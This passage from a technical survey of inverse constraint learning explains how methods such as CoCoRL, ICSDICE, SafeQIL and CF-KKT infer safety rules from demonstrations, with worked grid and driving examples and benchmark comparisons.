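After four demonstrations, eight cells remain unvisited. A cell could be unvisited whether it is forbidden or free, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of forbidden cells. Only three remain once we account for the shorter paths that nobody took.

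A path the demonstrator passed up shows only that at least one cell on it is forbidden. If the path has ten unvisited cells, it is unclear which are forbidden. Chou and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by changing only a small stretch of a demonstration. If changing a single step gives the path a higher reward, the new cell must be forbidden.

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, use distance instead. They treat states on higher-reward paths as unlabelled, since some are allowed and some aren't, and mark those far enough from every demonstrated state as forbidden. The user chooses the distance threshold. At zero, nearly every state that the demonstrators didn't visit counts as forbidden, which is the trivial answer again. Even at larger thresholds, the method assumes that the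 unfamiliar part of the path is the forbidden part, which is reasonable but may be wrong.

All of this requires knowing or simulating where an untried path leads. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) instead learns a model of the environment from the demonstrations. It uses the model to generate higher-reward behaviour close to what the demonstrators did, and treats that behaviour as evidence of what is forbidden. An error in the learned model can then make the method forbid something that is allowed, much as an error in a value network misleads an offline agent.

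### What over-broad prohibitions cost

Forbidding too much may do no harm on the task the demonstrators performed. An agent that has to walk to the same goal will take the middle route whether or not the learner has also forbidden the long one. The extra constraint causes trouble when the task changes. If the agent next has to deliver a parcel to an address on the long route, it will refuse for no good reason.

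Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, infer constraints through a kind of game. One player looks for a policy with a high reward, and the other looks for a constraint that penalises this policy more than it penalises the expert. If the policy includes some randomness, as is common, it occasionally visits every state that it can reach. The second player then does best by forbidding every state that the expert didn't visit, so the resulting constraint forbids, as they put it, "all untaken rather than just unsafe behavior".

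Their remedy is to use demonstrations of several tasks that share the same safety rules. A kitchen robot shouldn't break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. Someone making toast never goes near the sink, but someone washing up does, which shows that going there is allowed in both tasks. Each task also has its own known reward, so demonstrators pass up different rewarding actions in each one.

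Identifying the constraint exactly can take a very large number of tasks. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible with as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, provided that the constraint restricts each expert. For a 9-by-9 grid with eight moves, that would be 648 policies. They consider exact recovery the wrong goal for realistic problems and aim for a policy that performs as well as the expert and is about as safe.

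### When a detour proves little

Inferring constraints from the reward a demonstrator passed up is only as reliable as the assumed reward. Liu and colleagues note that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, and the field assumes a known reward partly to get around this. If the assumed reward is wrong, the learner will mistake the demonstrator's preferences for constraints.

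Drivers often don't take the quickest route. For *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, Zhu and Levinson (2015) put GPS devices in the cars of residents of Minneapolis and St Paul for up to 13 weeks. Only about 34 per cent of all trips, and 13.5 per cent of commutes, followed the quickest route exactly. In about half of the trips the chosen route took less than 30 seconds longer than the quickest one, and in almost 90 per cent it took less than five minutes longer. The drivers may have dropped off a child, stopped for coffee or preferred another road. A learner that took travel time as the whole reward would have wrongly inferred that many of the quicker roads were closed.

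*Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities* (Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) analysed 552,478 walks by 14,380 people in Boston and San Francisco. These walks were also consistently longer than the shortest path, and people tended to choose different routes when the start and destination were swapped. Prohibitions explain this pattern poorly, because a street closed to pedestrians is normally closed in both directions. Bongiorno and colleagues suggest that people prefer streets that point towards the goal. A model based on this idea predicted the walks better than one in which people minimise distance with some random error, though the difference shrank as the walks got longer.

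One precaution is to learn the reward from the same people when the suspected constraint is absent, as Scobee and Sastry did in the room without the obstacle. This is possible only if the constraint has not always been there, as with a new obstacle or an injury.

Misjudging how careful the demonstrators are causes another kind of error. If the walkers in the three-route example are assumed to be careless, with β = 0.1 instead of 1, the routes have probabilities of 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24, so the absence of even the long route from the demonstrations is surprising. Forbidding the short route lowers the KL divergence by 0.51, and forbidding the long one lowers it by another 0.51, so the learner forbids both. Assuming that careful demonstrators are careless therefore leads to the trivial answer in spite of the threshold. The opposite mistake makes the learner treat small detours as stronger evidence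 of constraints than they are.

Chou and colleagues allow for imperfect demonstrators by assuming that nobody exceeds the lowest possible cost by more than a fraction δ. A demonstration of cost c then proves only that paths with a cost below c/(1 + δ) are forbidden. If δ is 0.2, the limit for someone who walks the route of length 4 is 4/1.2, or 3.33, so the walk still proves that the route of length 3 is closed. If δ is 0.5, the limit falls to 2.67 and the walk no longer proves this. In Zhu and Levinson's data, about 30 per cent of commutes took at least 20 per cent longer than the quickest route, so even with δ = 0.2 the method would wrongly infer that many open routes are closed.

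The formula from Stocking and colleagues treats each demonstration as independent, which is a problem when people act out of habit. A commuter who picked a road years ago and has driven it a hundred times since provides something closer to one demonstration than to a hundred.

A single violation can prevent the algorithm from learning a constraint. Suppose 99 walkers avoid the short route and one takes it. Any constraint that forbids the short route has a likelihood of zero, so the algorithm can't choose it. Forbidding the long route alone lowers the divergence by only 0.005, so the algorithm forbids nothing. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and hoped to relax this requirement later.

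### Proven safe, proven unsafe and undecided

A learner can label some states "unsure" instead of allowed or forbidden. In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019) consider every constraint that is consistent with both the demonstrations and the passed-up paths. A state is guaranteed safe if all of these constraints allow it, guaranteed unsafe if all of them forbid it, and "unsure" otherwise. To classify a state, the algorithm first assumes that it is unsafe and looks for a consistent constraint. If there is none, the state is guaranteed safe. The algorithm then assumes that the state is safe and searches again, and if there is no consistent constraint, the state is guaranteed unsafe.

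In the grid of 25 cells, the 17 cells that the demonstrators visited are safe. Of the other eight, six are forbidden in all three remaining possibilities. The last two are undecided because every higher-reward path through one of them also goes through the other, so the learner knows only that at least one is forbidden.

On a grid like this, a learner can never prove that an unvisited cell is safe, because forbidding every unvisited cell is always consistent with the paths the demonstrators took and the ones they passed up. It can sometimes prove this if it knows something about the shape of the constraint. Suppose the forbidden settings of a machine's dial form a single unbroken range. The demonstrators have used settings 2 and 8, and a passed-up reward has shown that 5 is forbidden. Setting 1 must then be safe, although nobody has tried it, because a range that contains both 1 and 5 would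 also contain 2. Setting 9 is safe for the same reason, while 3, 4, 6 and 7 are undecided. But if there are really two forbidden ranges, setting 1 may be dangerous.

A learner usually can't identify everything that is forbidden. Chou and colleagues proved in 2018 that it can show states to be unsafe only in the outer shell of the forbidden area, no deeper than the system can move in one step. People who walk around a pond show that its edge is off limits, because a path that clipped the edge would be shorter. But any path through the middle also crosses the edge, so it gives no separate evidence about the middle. This matters little if the edge keeps the agent out, but the learner can't always prove that the whole edge is forbidden. People walking along a straight bank are already on the shortest path, so they give no evidence that the water beside them is off limits.

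The cautious way to use the three groups is to stay among the states proven safe. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, found that this is often impossible, because the safe states may be few or may not connect the start to the goal. A robot arm in a cluttered home would need demonstrations that come up against every object in it. They therefore let the robot plan through undecided states, as long as the whole plan is safe with at least a chosen probability. As it moves, the robot updates its beliefs from what it senses and plans again.

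The same idea applies to the two undecided cells in the grid. If the three remaining possibilities are equally likely, each cell is forbidden in two of them, so a plan through either one has a two-thirds risk of breaking the constraint, which would exceed any sensible limit. If the robot's sensors then show that one cell is free, the other must be forbidden, and the robot can plan through the free one with no risk from the unknown constraint.

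## Convex Constraint Learning: allowing only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour

Inferring a prohibition from reward that demonstrators passed up requires knowing what they wanted. In ordinary traffic nobody knows this. One driver is late for work and another is in no hurry, yet both follow the same rules. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces convex constraint learning for reinforcement learning (CoCoRL), which doesn't need the rewards and assumes only that the demonstrators behaved safely. It permits any policy whose overall behaviour is a weighted average of what the demonstrators did, and rejects all others.

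### Why an average of safe policies is safe

CoCoRL describes each state and action by a list of features, which are numbers between 0 and 1. In driving, one feature might be 1 whenever the car is over the speed limit and 0 otherwise. The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals it runs up on average:

f(π) = E[Σ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ)]

With γ = 0.9, a driver who always speeds has a total of 10 for the speeding feature, and one who speeds a fifth of the time has a total of 2. Each policy becomes a single point whose coordinates are its totals for each feature.

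The method assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of the features. It doesn't need to know the weights, φ, or the limit, ξ. A policy is safe if φ · f(π) ≤ ξ for every cost. Now take two safe policies, and a third whose feature expectations lie on the straight line between theirs, a share λ from the first and 1 − λ from the second. Its cost is

λ × φ · f(π₁) + (1 − λ) × φ · f(π₂) ≤ λξ + (1 − λ)ξ = ξ

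so the third policy is safe too. One way to produce such a policy is to toss a coin before each journey and then drive like one demonstrator or the other throughout. This averages the totals and leaves the individual actions alone, so it doesn't steer the car into an obstacle halfway between a left-hand and a right-hand route.

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The convex hull of a group of points is the smallest convex set containing them, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. CoCoRL permits exactly the policies whose feature expectations lie in the hull of the demonstrations. The argument above proves that all of these policies are safe, even if the demonstrators are slow or clumsy, as long as they keep within the limits. Each flat side of the hull corresponds to a linear inequality, so a standard algorithm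 for constrained Markov decision processes can treat the sides as costs and limits and look for the best policy for a new reward.

### Three drivers and two limits

Suppose the two features are speeding and tailgating, measured as shares of the time. Three drivers have the values (0.2, 0.2), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6), and the real limits, which the learner doesn't know, are 0.7 on each feature. The hull is a triangle with three sides:

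speeding ≥ 0.2, tailgating ≥ 0.2, speeding + tailgating ≤ 0.8

A new policy at (0.3, 0.4) is inside because it is a mixture of one quarter the first driver, one quarter the second and one half the third. CoCoRL rejects (0.5, 0.5) because the two values sum to 1.0, although both are well under the real limits. It also rejects (0.1, 0.1), although both values are lower than in any demonstration.

Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a learner can't safely permit any policy outside the hull. For any such policy, some set of constraints would make that policy unsafe and every demonstrator's behaviour optimal. The simplest such set permits only the hull. The real rule might be a cap of 0.8 on the total, which would make (0.5, 0.5) a violation. A minimum of 0.2 sounds absurd for tailgating, but if the features were the doses of two drugs, half the usual dose of both might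 be dangerous. The three points would be the same in either case.

An extra assumption about the costs can allow the two refused points. The table shows what each assumption allows and how much of the truly safe area it covers, if policies exist for every combination of values.

| Added assumption | Permitted region | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | Share of safe area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The triangle | Refused | Refused | 16% |
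| Less of a feature is never less safe | Each at most 0.6, total at most 0.8 | Permitted | Refused | 57% |
| Each limit is a cap on one feature alone | Each at most 0.6 | Permitted | Permitted | 73% |

In the second row, the learner is given the sign of the costs. In the third, it is given their directions but not the limits. Neither row allows (0.65, 0.65), because no driver went above 0.6 in either coordinate. Allowing it would require demonstrations closer to the limits.

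Lindner and colleagues show in an appendix that the learner can also prove some policies unsafe if each demonstrator was optimal for some linear reward and did not value all the demonstrations equally. The driver at (0.2, 0.2) could have behaved like either of the others but didn't. If that choice was optimal, the driver must have disliked at least one of speeding and tailgating and liked neither. The driver would therefore have preferred (0.1, 0.1), so some constraint must forbid it. The optimality assumption changes (0.1, 0.1), the mildest point, from refused to proven unsafe, but leaves (0.5, 0.5) undecided. The conclusion about (0.1, 0.1) is false because the driver wasn't optimal. Inference from a known reward has the same weakness, since it also treats habits and preferences as rules.

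### How the permitted set grows

A new demonstration enlarges the hull only if it lies outside the current one, so CoCoRL learns little more from a hundred similar drivers than from one. Lindner and colleagues get varied demonstrations by assuming that the demonstrators had different rewards. They define regret as the gap in reward between the best safe policy for a new task and the best policy CoCoRL permits. They also assume that rewards are linear in the features, that each demonstrator was optimal, and that the new task's reward comes from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards.

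For a linear reward, some corner of the true safe set is always optimal. In the driving example the true set is a square with four corners. A new task can have regret only if nobody has yet demonstrated its corner, much as pessimistic value iteration needs data that cover one good policy. If the four corners are equally popular, the chance that a new task's corner is still missing after k demonstrations is (3/4)^k, which is 5.6 per cent after 10 and 0.3 per cent after 20. Rarer corners take longer to appear. One that suits one driver in a hundred is still missing after 100 demonstrations 37 per cent of the time, although only one new task in a hundred would need it. The general theorem doesn't assume that any corner is popular, so for four corners it guarantees a 95 per cent chance of zero regret only after about 350 demonstrations.

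The number of corners can rise steeply with the number of features. With ten constraints, the usual bound is on the order of 100 corners for four features and 10 billion for 20. In simulations of a single decision, CoCoRL needed more demonstrations as the number of features rose, but the number of true constraints made no noticeable difference.

The regret also vanishes in the limit if the demonstrators are imperfect but favour policies with higher returns. However, the theorem doesn't give a useful estimate of how many demonstrations this takes. With four features, γ = 0.9 and moderately careful demonstrators (β = 1), its formula gives about 10¹⁸. Noisy demonstrators also almost never land exactly on a corner, so in practice regret should shrink without reaching zero.

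The guarantee so far assumes that the feature expectations are known, but in practice they must be estimated from a limited number of journeys. If a driver's recorded journeys include more speeding than usual, the estimated point may lie beyond a real limit, and the hull will then extend beyond it too. With estimated expectations, the guarantee is only that, with high probability, no limit is exceeded by more than ε. Halving ε takes four times as many journeys from each driver. A stricter version permits only points that lie inside every hull consistent with the estimation error, but with few journeys there may be no such points.

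### Gridworlds: level with imitation until the dynamics change

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 limited cells, where four constraints capped how often the agent could visit the limited cells. A fifth of the time, the agent made a random move instead of the one it chose. They ran each test with 100 random seeds. One comparison was an idealised form of imitation that stores each demonstrator's exact policy and, for a new reward, replays the one that earns the most.

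CoCoRL always returned safe policies, and they approached the best safe policy as demonstrations accumulated. But they did exactly as well as idealised imitation, both with familiar rewards and with a new set of goals. In the grids, the 500 features record how often the agent takes each action in each cell, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. A weighted sum over a convex hull always reaches its maximum at a corner, and every corner of this hull is one demonstrator's policy. Mixing demonstrations therefore could not improve on choosing the best one.

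The two methods gave different results when the agent learned in the unreliable grid and then acted in one where every move succeeded. The stored policies now broke the constraints, because the same choices led to different visits. CoCoRL, which carries over the limits on visits and works out a new policy for the new grid, stayed safe. The experiment did not test the reverse change, from reliable to unreliable movement.

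### The intersection and the car that stands still

The second test used a driving simulator in which a car at a four-way intersection can turn left, turn right or go straight. The simulated demonstrators had different destinations and preferences about speed and heading, but they all kept within the same four limits. Roughly, they could speed in at most 20 per cent of steps, drive too close to another car in at most 20 per cent, be off the road in at most 10 per cent and collide in at most 5 per cent. Because these constraints are soft, a policy that counts as "safe" can still crash occasionally.

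Lindner and colleagues searched for a policy inside the hull by trying many random settings of a driving controller, keeping the best few and sampling again around them. Every policy they found inside the hull was within the true limits. But when there were few demonstrations and the hull was small, the search sometimes found no policy inside it. The car then used a default controller that stops before the intersection and earns a return of zero. The car earned high returns only with about 200 demonstrations.

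This failure is partly due to the search, since a better one might find a narrow permitted region that random sampling misses. But the region is hard to find because the demonstrations are narrow, so the car doesn't move. The default also depends on someone knowing in advance, from a source other than the demonstrations, that standing still is safe at this spot. It would not be safe on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway.

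Idealised imitation got more reward than CoCoRL when the task and traffic stayed the same, because it had perfect copies of the demonstrators and didn't rely on a search that could fail. CoCoRL did better in two transfer tests. In the first, all the demonstrators turned left or right, and the new task was to go straight. Imitation did much worse because it could only replay turns, while CoCoRL learned to drive straight across within the limits. In the second, the demonstrators drove among defensive drivers who kept their distance, but the policies were tested among aggressive drivers who didn't. CoCoRL's policies stayed safe, while the imitated ones became unsafe.

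CoCoRL passed the second test partly because the policy search ran again among the aggressive drivers. The search uses trial drives, which can break the limits before it settles on a policy that respects them. The guarantee covers only the chosen policy. Violations during the search do no harm in a simulator, but they could on a road.

### Why a learned penalty fails

An alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that explains the demonstrated behaviour. Lindner and colleagues built three versions for comparison. The first inferred a separate reward for each demonstrator and added the average to the new task's reward. The second learned a reward for each demonstrator and one penalty shared by all. The third was given the demonstrators' true rewards and learned only the shared penalty. In the gridworlds, all three broke the limits, including the one given the true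 rewards. At the intersection, their returns were decent and they usually avoided crashes, which lower the return anyway. But they broke the limits that conflicted with the reward, such as speed and distance, and did so much more often when the task changed.

Adding a penalty to the reward can't always enforce a limit. Suppose a workshop always runs one of two machines and may use each at most half the time. The only permitted policy is to use each exactly half the time. A reward that makes this policy optimal must value the machines equally, but then running one machine all day is also optimal, and that breaks a limit. Sharing one penalty across tasks doesn't help. If one task rewards both machines equally and another gives a reward 1 higher for the second machine, the penalty would have to cancel a difference of 0 in the first task and 1 in the second. Kim and colleagues, whose multi-task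 method also learns a shared constraint, avoid this conflict by scaling the constraint separately for each task.

### How much the features decide

Kim and colleagues call CoCoRL elegant but object that a learner made to replay expert behaviour "cannot meaningfully generalize" and may do extremely badly on a new task. Liu and colleagues make the same objection in their survey and describe the hull as a worst-case constraint, the opposite of a minimal one. The objection is right for the gridworlds, because the hull there contains only mixtures of stored policies. It doesn't apply to the intersection, where the car drove straight across without any demonstrations of doing so.

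The difference comes from leaving some features out. The simulator describes driving by nine features, including whether the car reached its goal by turning left, turning right or going straight. To infer the constraints, Lindner and colleagues used only the four that record speeding, closeness, collisions and leaving the road. With all nine, every demonstration in the first transfer test would have had a zero for going straight, so the hull would have excluded any car that went straight. They note that the method also works with all nine features, but needs more, and more varied, demonstrations to learn that the other five are harmless.

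Restricting the method to four features therefore assumes that direction, speed below the limit and heading can't matter to safety. That assumption is reasonable for this intersection, and it explains how the method can go beyond copying the demonstrations without contradicting the proof that nothing outside the hull is guaranteed safe. If the designer leaves out a feature that matters, the cost is no longer a weighted sum of the remaining features, so the guarantee fails and the permitted set can include unsafe behaviour. Including every feature, however, makes the method close to imitation.

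Even with the four well-chosen features, the strict rule can exclude the best-behaved car, one that never speeds, tailgates, collides or leaves the road. Such a car scores zero on all four features. Because the features can't be negative, a mixture of demonstrations can score zero on all four only if at least one demonstrator did.

### Extensions and criticism since 2025

The choice of features also affects whether constraints carry over to a different machine. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that methods like the one from Kim and colleagues learn the set of states from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid the obstacles, which is larger than the obstacles themselves. In a simulation with about 200 pairs of starts and goals around a round obstacle, the forbidden region learned from a sluggish car was larger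 than the one learned from an agile car. An agile car given the sluggish car's constraint will therefore avoid places where it would be safe. They suggest learning constraints on features that don't depend on the vehicle. Time spent too close to another car is roughly such a feature, but CoCoRL with raw positions and speeds as features would probably have the same problem.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) returns to guessing specific prohibitions, in the same setting as CoCoRL, where people with different unknown preferences share the same constraints. Its method groups the demonstrators, learns a reward for each group, then adds shared prohibitions one at a time, as Scobee and Sastry did. In a 6-by-6 grid, half of 20 unlabelled walks came from an agent that liked grass and half from one that liked rocks, and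 neither could enter water. The method correctly forbade the water, but it also forbade ordinary cells that neither agent had any reason to visit. False prohibitions again became rarer with more demonstrations. Over 50 repetitions of the grid test, about 87 per cent of the cells it forbade were really forbidden. Treating all the walkers as one group gave 86 per cent, so modelling their different tastes contributed little. The method can permit cells and routes that CoCoRL would refuse, but it does not guarantee that they are safe.

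The hull doesn't scale to large numbers of features. Quickhull, the standard algorithm for building it, takes on the order of N^(d/2) steps for N points and d features. For 200 demonstrations, that is about 40,000 steps with four features and 10²³ with 20. Having many features also makes the hull very thin, since 4,000 points in 4,000 dimensions enclose no volume.

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, ran into this when they applied the idea to language models, using the model's internal activations as features. They kept a flat-sided permitted region but no longer defined it as a convex hull. Their method, Safety Polytope, learns the sides from examples labelled safe or unsafe. If the activations leave the region while the model is writing a response, the method adjusts them slightly to bring them back inside. Across three models and nine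 kinds of attack, this lowered the attack success rate more than most other defences did, without reducing scores on a test of general knowledge. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) continues this work, in which training produced a boundary between safe and unsafe made of just two planes.

Learning the region from labels removes both CoCoRL's main weakness and its main strength. The region can extend well past the safe examples, so it may permit a harmless response unlike any of them. But learning it requires examples of harm, which CoCoRL doesn't, and the region may also include an unsafe response unlike the labelled ones.

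## Learning constraints from fixed data alone

Safety Polytope needs labelled examples of harm, and CoCoRL's policy search used trial drives. A hospital that wants to learn from its records which treatments its doctors avoid on purpose may have no such labels and cannot try out policies on patients. Few methods work in this setting. Liu and colleagues' survey lists 18 algorithms, and only six handle demonstrations that cover just part of the environment.

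### Why most methods need to experiment

Most constraint inference repeatedly compares a policy's behaviour with the demonstrations and revises the constraints. In the neural-network version, the learner keeps a number φ(s, a) between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the pair is allowed. Each revision changes the network in the direction

(average of ∇log φ over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇log φ over the current policy's behaviour)

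where ∇log φ is the adjustment that would raise φ. The estimate therefore rises where the demonstrators go more often than the policy, and falls where the policy goes more often. The policy's behaviour normally comes from trial runs.

In the three-route example, an unconstrained walker takes the short route 73 per cent of the time and the demonstrators never do, so φ falls for that route. A learner that has only recordings of the middle route has no data showing that the short route exists. It can compute the average over the demonstrations but not the average over the policy's behaviour. If it drops the second average, it raises φ wherever the demonstrators went and learns no prohibitions. If it instead counts everything unrecorded as the policy's behaviour, it reaches the trivial solution of forbidding everything the demonstrators didn't do. It also can't run the finished policy to check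 that it behaves like the demonstrators.

### Recorded behaviour that earns more than the expert

Quan, Xu and Liu (2024), in *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*, take the missing behaviour from a second dataset, recorded from policies that may break the rules. Their method, ICSDICE, relies on a technique for judging a policy without running it. Suppose a state-action pair makes up 1 per cent of the data and would make up 5 per cent of some policy's behaviour. Its ratio is 5. Multiplying each recorded reward by its ratio and averaging over the data gives that policy's average reward. Methods of this family usually look for the visit frequencies d that maximise

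(average reward under d) − α × (how far d departs from the data)

among the frequencies that some policy could produce. ICSDICE uses the technique to find "superior" distributions, which earn more than the expert. As in the earlier work by Chou and colleagues, behaviour that beats an optimal expert must break a rule, so the learner raises the cost there. A further term encourages sparsity, which means keeping the cost at zero in most places.

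As a simplified example, suppose the data hold 100 walks: 50 by the expert on the middle route of length 4, 10 on the short route of length 3, and 40 on the long route of length 8. A ratio of 10 on the short walks and 0 on the rest gives an average reward of −3, which beats the expert's −4, so the learner forbids the short route. The long route can stay allowed, although the expert never took it, because no mix that includes it beats the short route alone. ICSDICE thus needs positive evidence to forbid a route.

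If nobody had recorded the short route, no ratio could add it to the reweighted data, since any multiple of zero is zero. With no evidence about the route, the learner would have to rely on the network's guess. *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset*, which studies the related problem of imitation, argues that existing methods of this kind either assume strict coverage or add a regularisation that limits their performance.

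ICSDICE takes no actions during training, but it relies on examples of bad behaviour collected beforehand. Its benchmark has five simulated robot tasks, each with about 50,000 transitions from an expert and 200,000 from other policies. Depending on the task, between 23 and 74 per cent of the transitions from other policies break the hidden rule. Violations in a simulator are harmless, but collecting similar data on a hospital ward or a road would mean finding or causing a great many real ones.

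Quan and colleagues report that ICSDICE recovered constraints accurately and beat the methods they compared it with. Later tests by Zhang and colleagues, who proposed a rival method in 2026, were less favourable. In one test, the constraint was known to be a limit on how far back a robot may go, and ICSDICE had to infer only the value of that limit, which was −3 for both robots. It inferred −1.23 for HalfCheetah, which bans almost 1.8 units of permitted ground, and −3.99 for a four-legged robot, which permits almost a full unit of forbidden ground.

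### A cap on the value of unfamiliar states

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, don't try to work out the rule at all. Their method, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to tell demonstrated states from the states the agent itself visits. The classifier's output φ(s) is the estimated probability that a state looks demonstrated. The agent then learns from a blended reward:

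φ(s) × (task reward) + (1 − φ(s)) × log φ(s)

With a task reward of 1, the penalized reward is 0.89 in a state with φ = 0.9 and −1.97 in a state with φ = 0.1. A path that enters unfamiliar states accumulates penalties until it returns to familiar ones.

The method also caps the value of unfamiliar states. For each one, it finds the closest demonstrated state and estimates the reward the demonstrator went on to earn from there. If that estimate is 10, a value of 14 in the unfamiliar state adds a penalty of 16 to the training loss, and a value of 7 adds nothing. (The printed formula selects the state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar, but the text describes choosing the closest.) The cap resembles CQL's penalty, except that CQL lowers the values of unrecorded actions in recorded states, while SafeQIL caps every action in an unfamiliar state.

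SafeQIL treats anything unfamiliar as bad by default, without checking whether the demonstrators gave up reward by avoiding it. The agent can still pass through unfamiliar states if the rewards beyond them are large enough.

SafeQIL learns from 40 human demonstrations per task and then from a million steps in the simulator, so it isn't an offline method. Nothing stops the agent from breaking the rules during those steps. The costs below come from test episodes after training, so they don't include those violations. The tasks are from Safety-Gymnasium, and the record-deletion test in the wrong-reward experiments came from a later version of it. VICRL, which is also online, infers an explicit constraint. Each cell gives average reward, then average cost.

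| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | Agent with no constraint | Human demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 5.3, 34 | 21.9, 63 | 27.5, 49 | 11.4, 0 |
| Drive in circles | 27.1, 29 | 26.3, 5 | 58.8, 392 | 24.3, 0 |
| Press buttons | −3.8, 70 | −14.1, 35 | 19.5, 299 | 14.1, 0 |
| Push a box | −0.6, 57 | −9.1, 56 | 1.5, 245 | 7.5, 0 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than the unconstrained agent on every task. On the goal task, its cost was 30 per cent lower, but its reward was 81 per cent lower. The human demonstrators earned twice as much reward as SafeQIL on that task without breaking a rule. On three of the four tasks, SafeQIL was less safe than its demonstrators and earned less reward. VICRL was so restrictive on the button task that its reward fell to −14, but on the goal task it broke more rules than the unconstrained agent.

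Removing parts of SafeQIL on the goal task shows where its caution comes from. Without the training term that ties values to the demonstrated rewards, the cost fell to 8 and the reward to −3.7, so the agent was fairly safe but useless. Without the penalty for unfamiliar states, the cost rose to 45 and the reward fell to 1.1. Removing the cap made much less difference: the reward was 4.3 and the cost was 29. Papadopoulos and Vouros report that results varied more between runs without the cap, but each figure comes from only three runs.

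More demonstrations didn't reliably help. With 40, 80, 160 and 320 demonstrations, SafeQIL's cost was 34, 30, 34 and 44 on the goal task, and 57, 58, 100 and 77 on the box task, where the reward stayed negative. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the human demonstrators changed their habits between recording sessions, so the larger sets contain conflicting responses to the same situation. A narrow set from a single session may be easier to learn from, much as narrow data from a competent source helped agents with wrong rewards.

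The same tests show how much the results can depend on hyperparameters. The researchers ran the neural-network method from Anwar and colleagues on 160 demonstrations of the goal task, using two sets of hyperparameters. One set gave a reward of −7.1 and a cost of 7, and the other gave a reward of 21.4 and a cost of 60, compared with a cost of 49 for the agent with no constraint. The first version had learned to do almost nothing, and the second had learned no useful prohibition. The researchers could tell these failures apart only because they could run both versions.

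### Imagined shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues' method, CF-KKT, simulates the missing behaviour with a model of the environment learned from the expert's transitions. It uses two kinds of evidence to learn a function c(s, a) that is positive for forbidden state-action pairs and zero or negative for allowed ones.

The first comes from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which any best solution to a constrained problem satisfies under mild assumptions. Suppose a driver's reward rises with speed v, at a rate of 1. Leaving out the physics of the car, the conditions at the chosen speed are

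λ × c′(v) = 1, λ ≥ 0, c(v) ≤ 0, λ × c(v) = 0

The first condition means that λ can't be zero, so the last one forces c(v) to be zero. A driver who holds a steady 100 km/h when going faster would increase the reward is therefore exactly at a limit. If going faster wouldn't increase the reward, λ can be zero, and we can't infer a limit from the driver's speed. CF-KKT applies these conditions only approximately, to one transition at a time. When Zhang and colleagues applied them to whole trajectories, training broke down numerically or the reward collapsed.

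The conditions say little about places the expert never went. For those, CF-KKT generates counterfactuals, which are altered versions of what the expert did.

1. It takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and makes 64 copies with random noise added to the actions.
2. It runs each copy, and the original actions, through the learned model.
3. It adds up the rewards and an estimate of what the final state is worth.
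4. It keeps the copies whose total beats the original, and trains c to be positive on average along them.

The estimate for the final state matters because a robot can collect more reward over 24 steps by lunging forward and then falling over. The method discards a copy that earns 3 more reward but ends in a state worth 5 less, and keeps it as evidence of a prohibition if the final state is worth only 1 less. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with an optimal expert and exact predictions, every copy the method keeps breaks the constraint somewhere.

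The predictions aren't exact, because a model trained only on expert data has to predict the results of heavily altered actions. The noise has a standard deviation of 2 on actions that range from −1 to 1, so an action in the middle of the range ends up at one of the extremes 62 per cent of the time. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that between 92 and 100 per cent of the kept copies contained a violation of the true rules. The evidence is weaker on Walker2d, because 74 per cent of the states in the benchmark's second dataset were also forbidden, compared with 97 per cent of those in the kept copies.

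### Too strict, too lenient and both at once

The next table shows the average number of steps, out of 1,000 in a test episode, that broke the hidden rule over ten runs. It also gives the average return where that is useful. "Shortcuts only" is CF-KKT trained on the imagined behaviour without the KKT conditions or any other training on the expert's own transitions.

| Task and what it forbids | ICSDICE, violations | CF-KKT, violations | CF-KKT, return | Shortcuts only, violations | Shortcuts only, return |
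|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, moving fast | 88 | 3 | 1,130 | 17 | 246 |
| Ant, fast joints | 82 | 15 | 2,449 | 163 | 276 |
| Hopper, bent foot joint | 111 | 18 | 454 | 2 | 112 |
| HalfCheetah, going far back | 83 | 54 | 2,338 | 0 | −3 |
| Walker2d, moving fast | 170 | 74 | 410 | 0 | −6 |

CF-KKT broke the rules less often than ICSDICE on all five tasks. Its return was slightly higher on the second and third tasks and lower on the other three. The ICSDICE results come from runs by its competitors, and both methods varied a lot between runs on some tasks.

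Training on shortcuts alone produced a constraint that rejected every transition in the second dataset. Two of the robots then did almost nothing, and so broke no rules. But on the second Ant task, the robot broke the rule more than ten times as often as with the full method. The benchmark uses the learned constraint to filter the policy's training data. A constraint that rejects nearly everything leaves little to learn from, which probably explains why this robot broke the rule instead of doing almost nothing.

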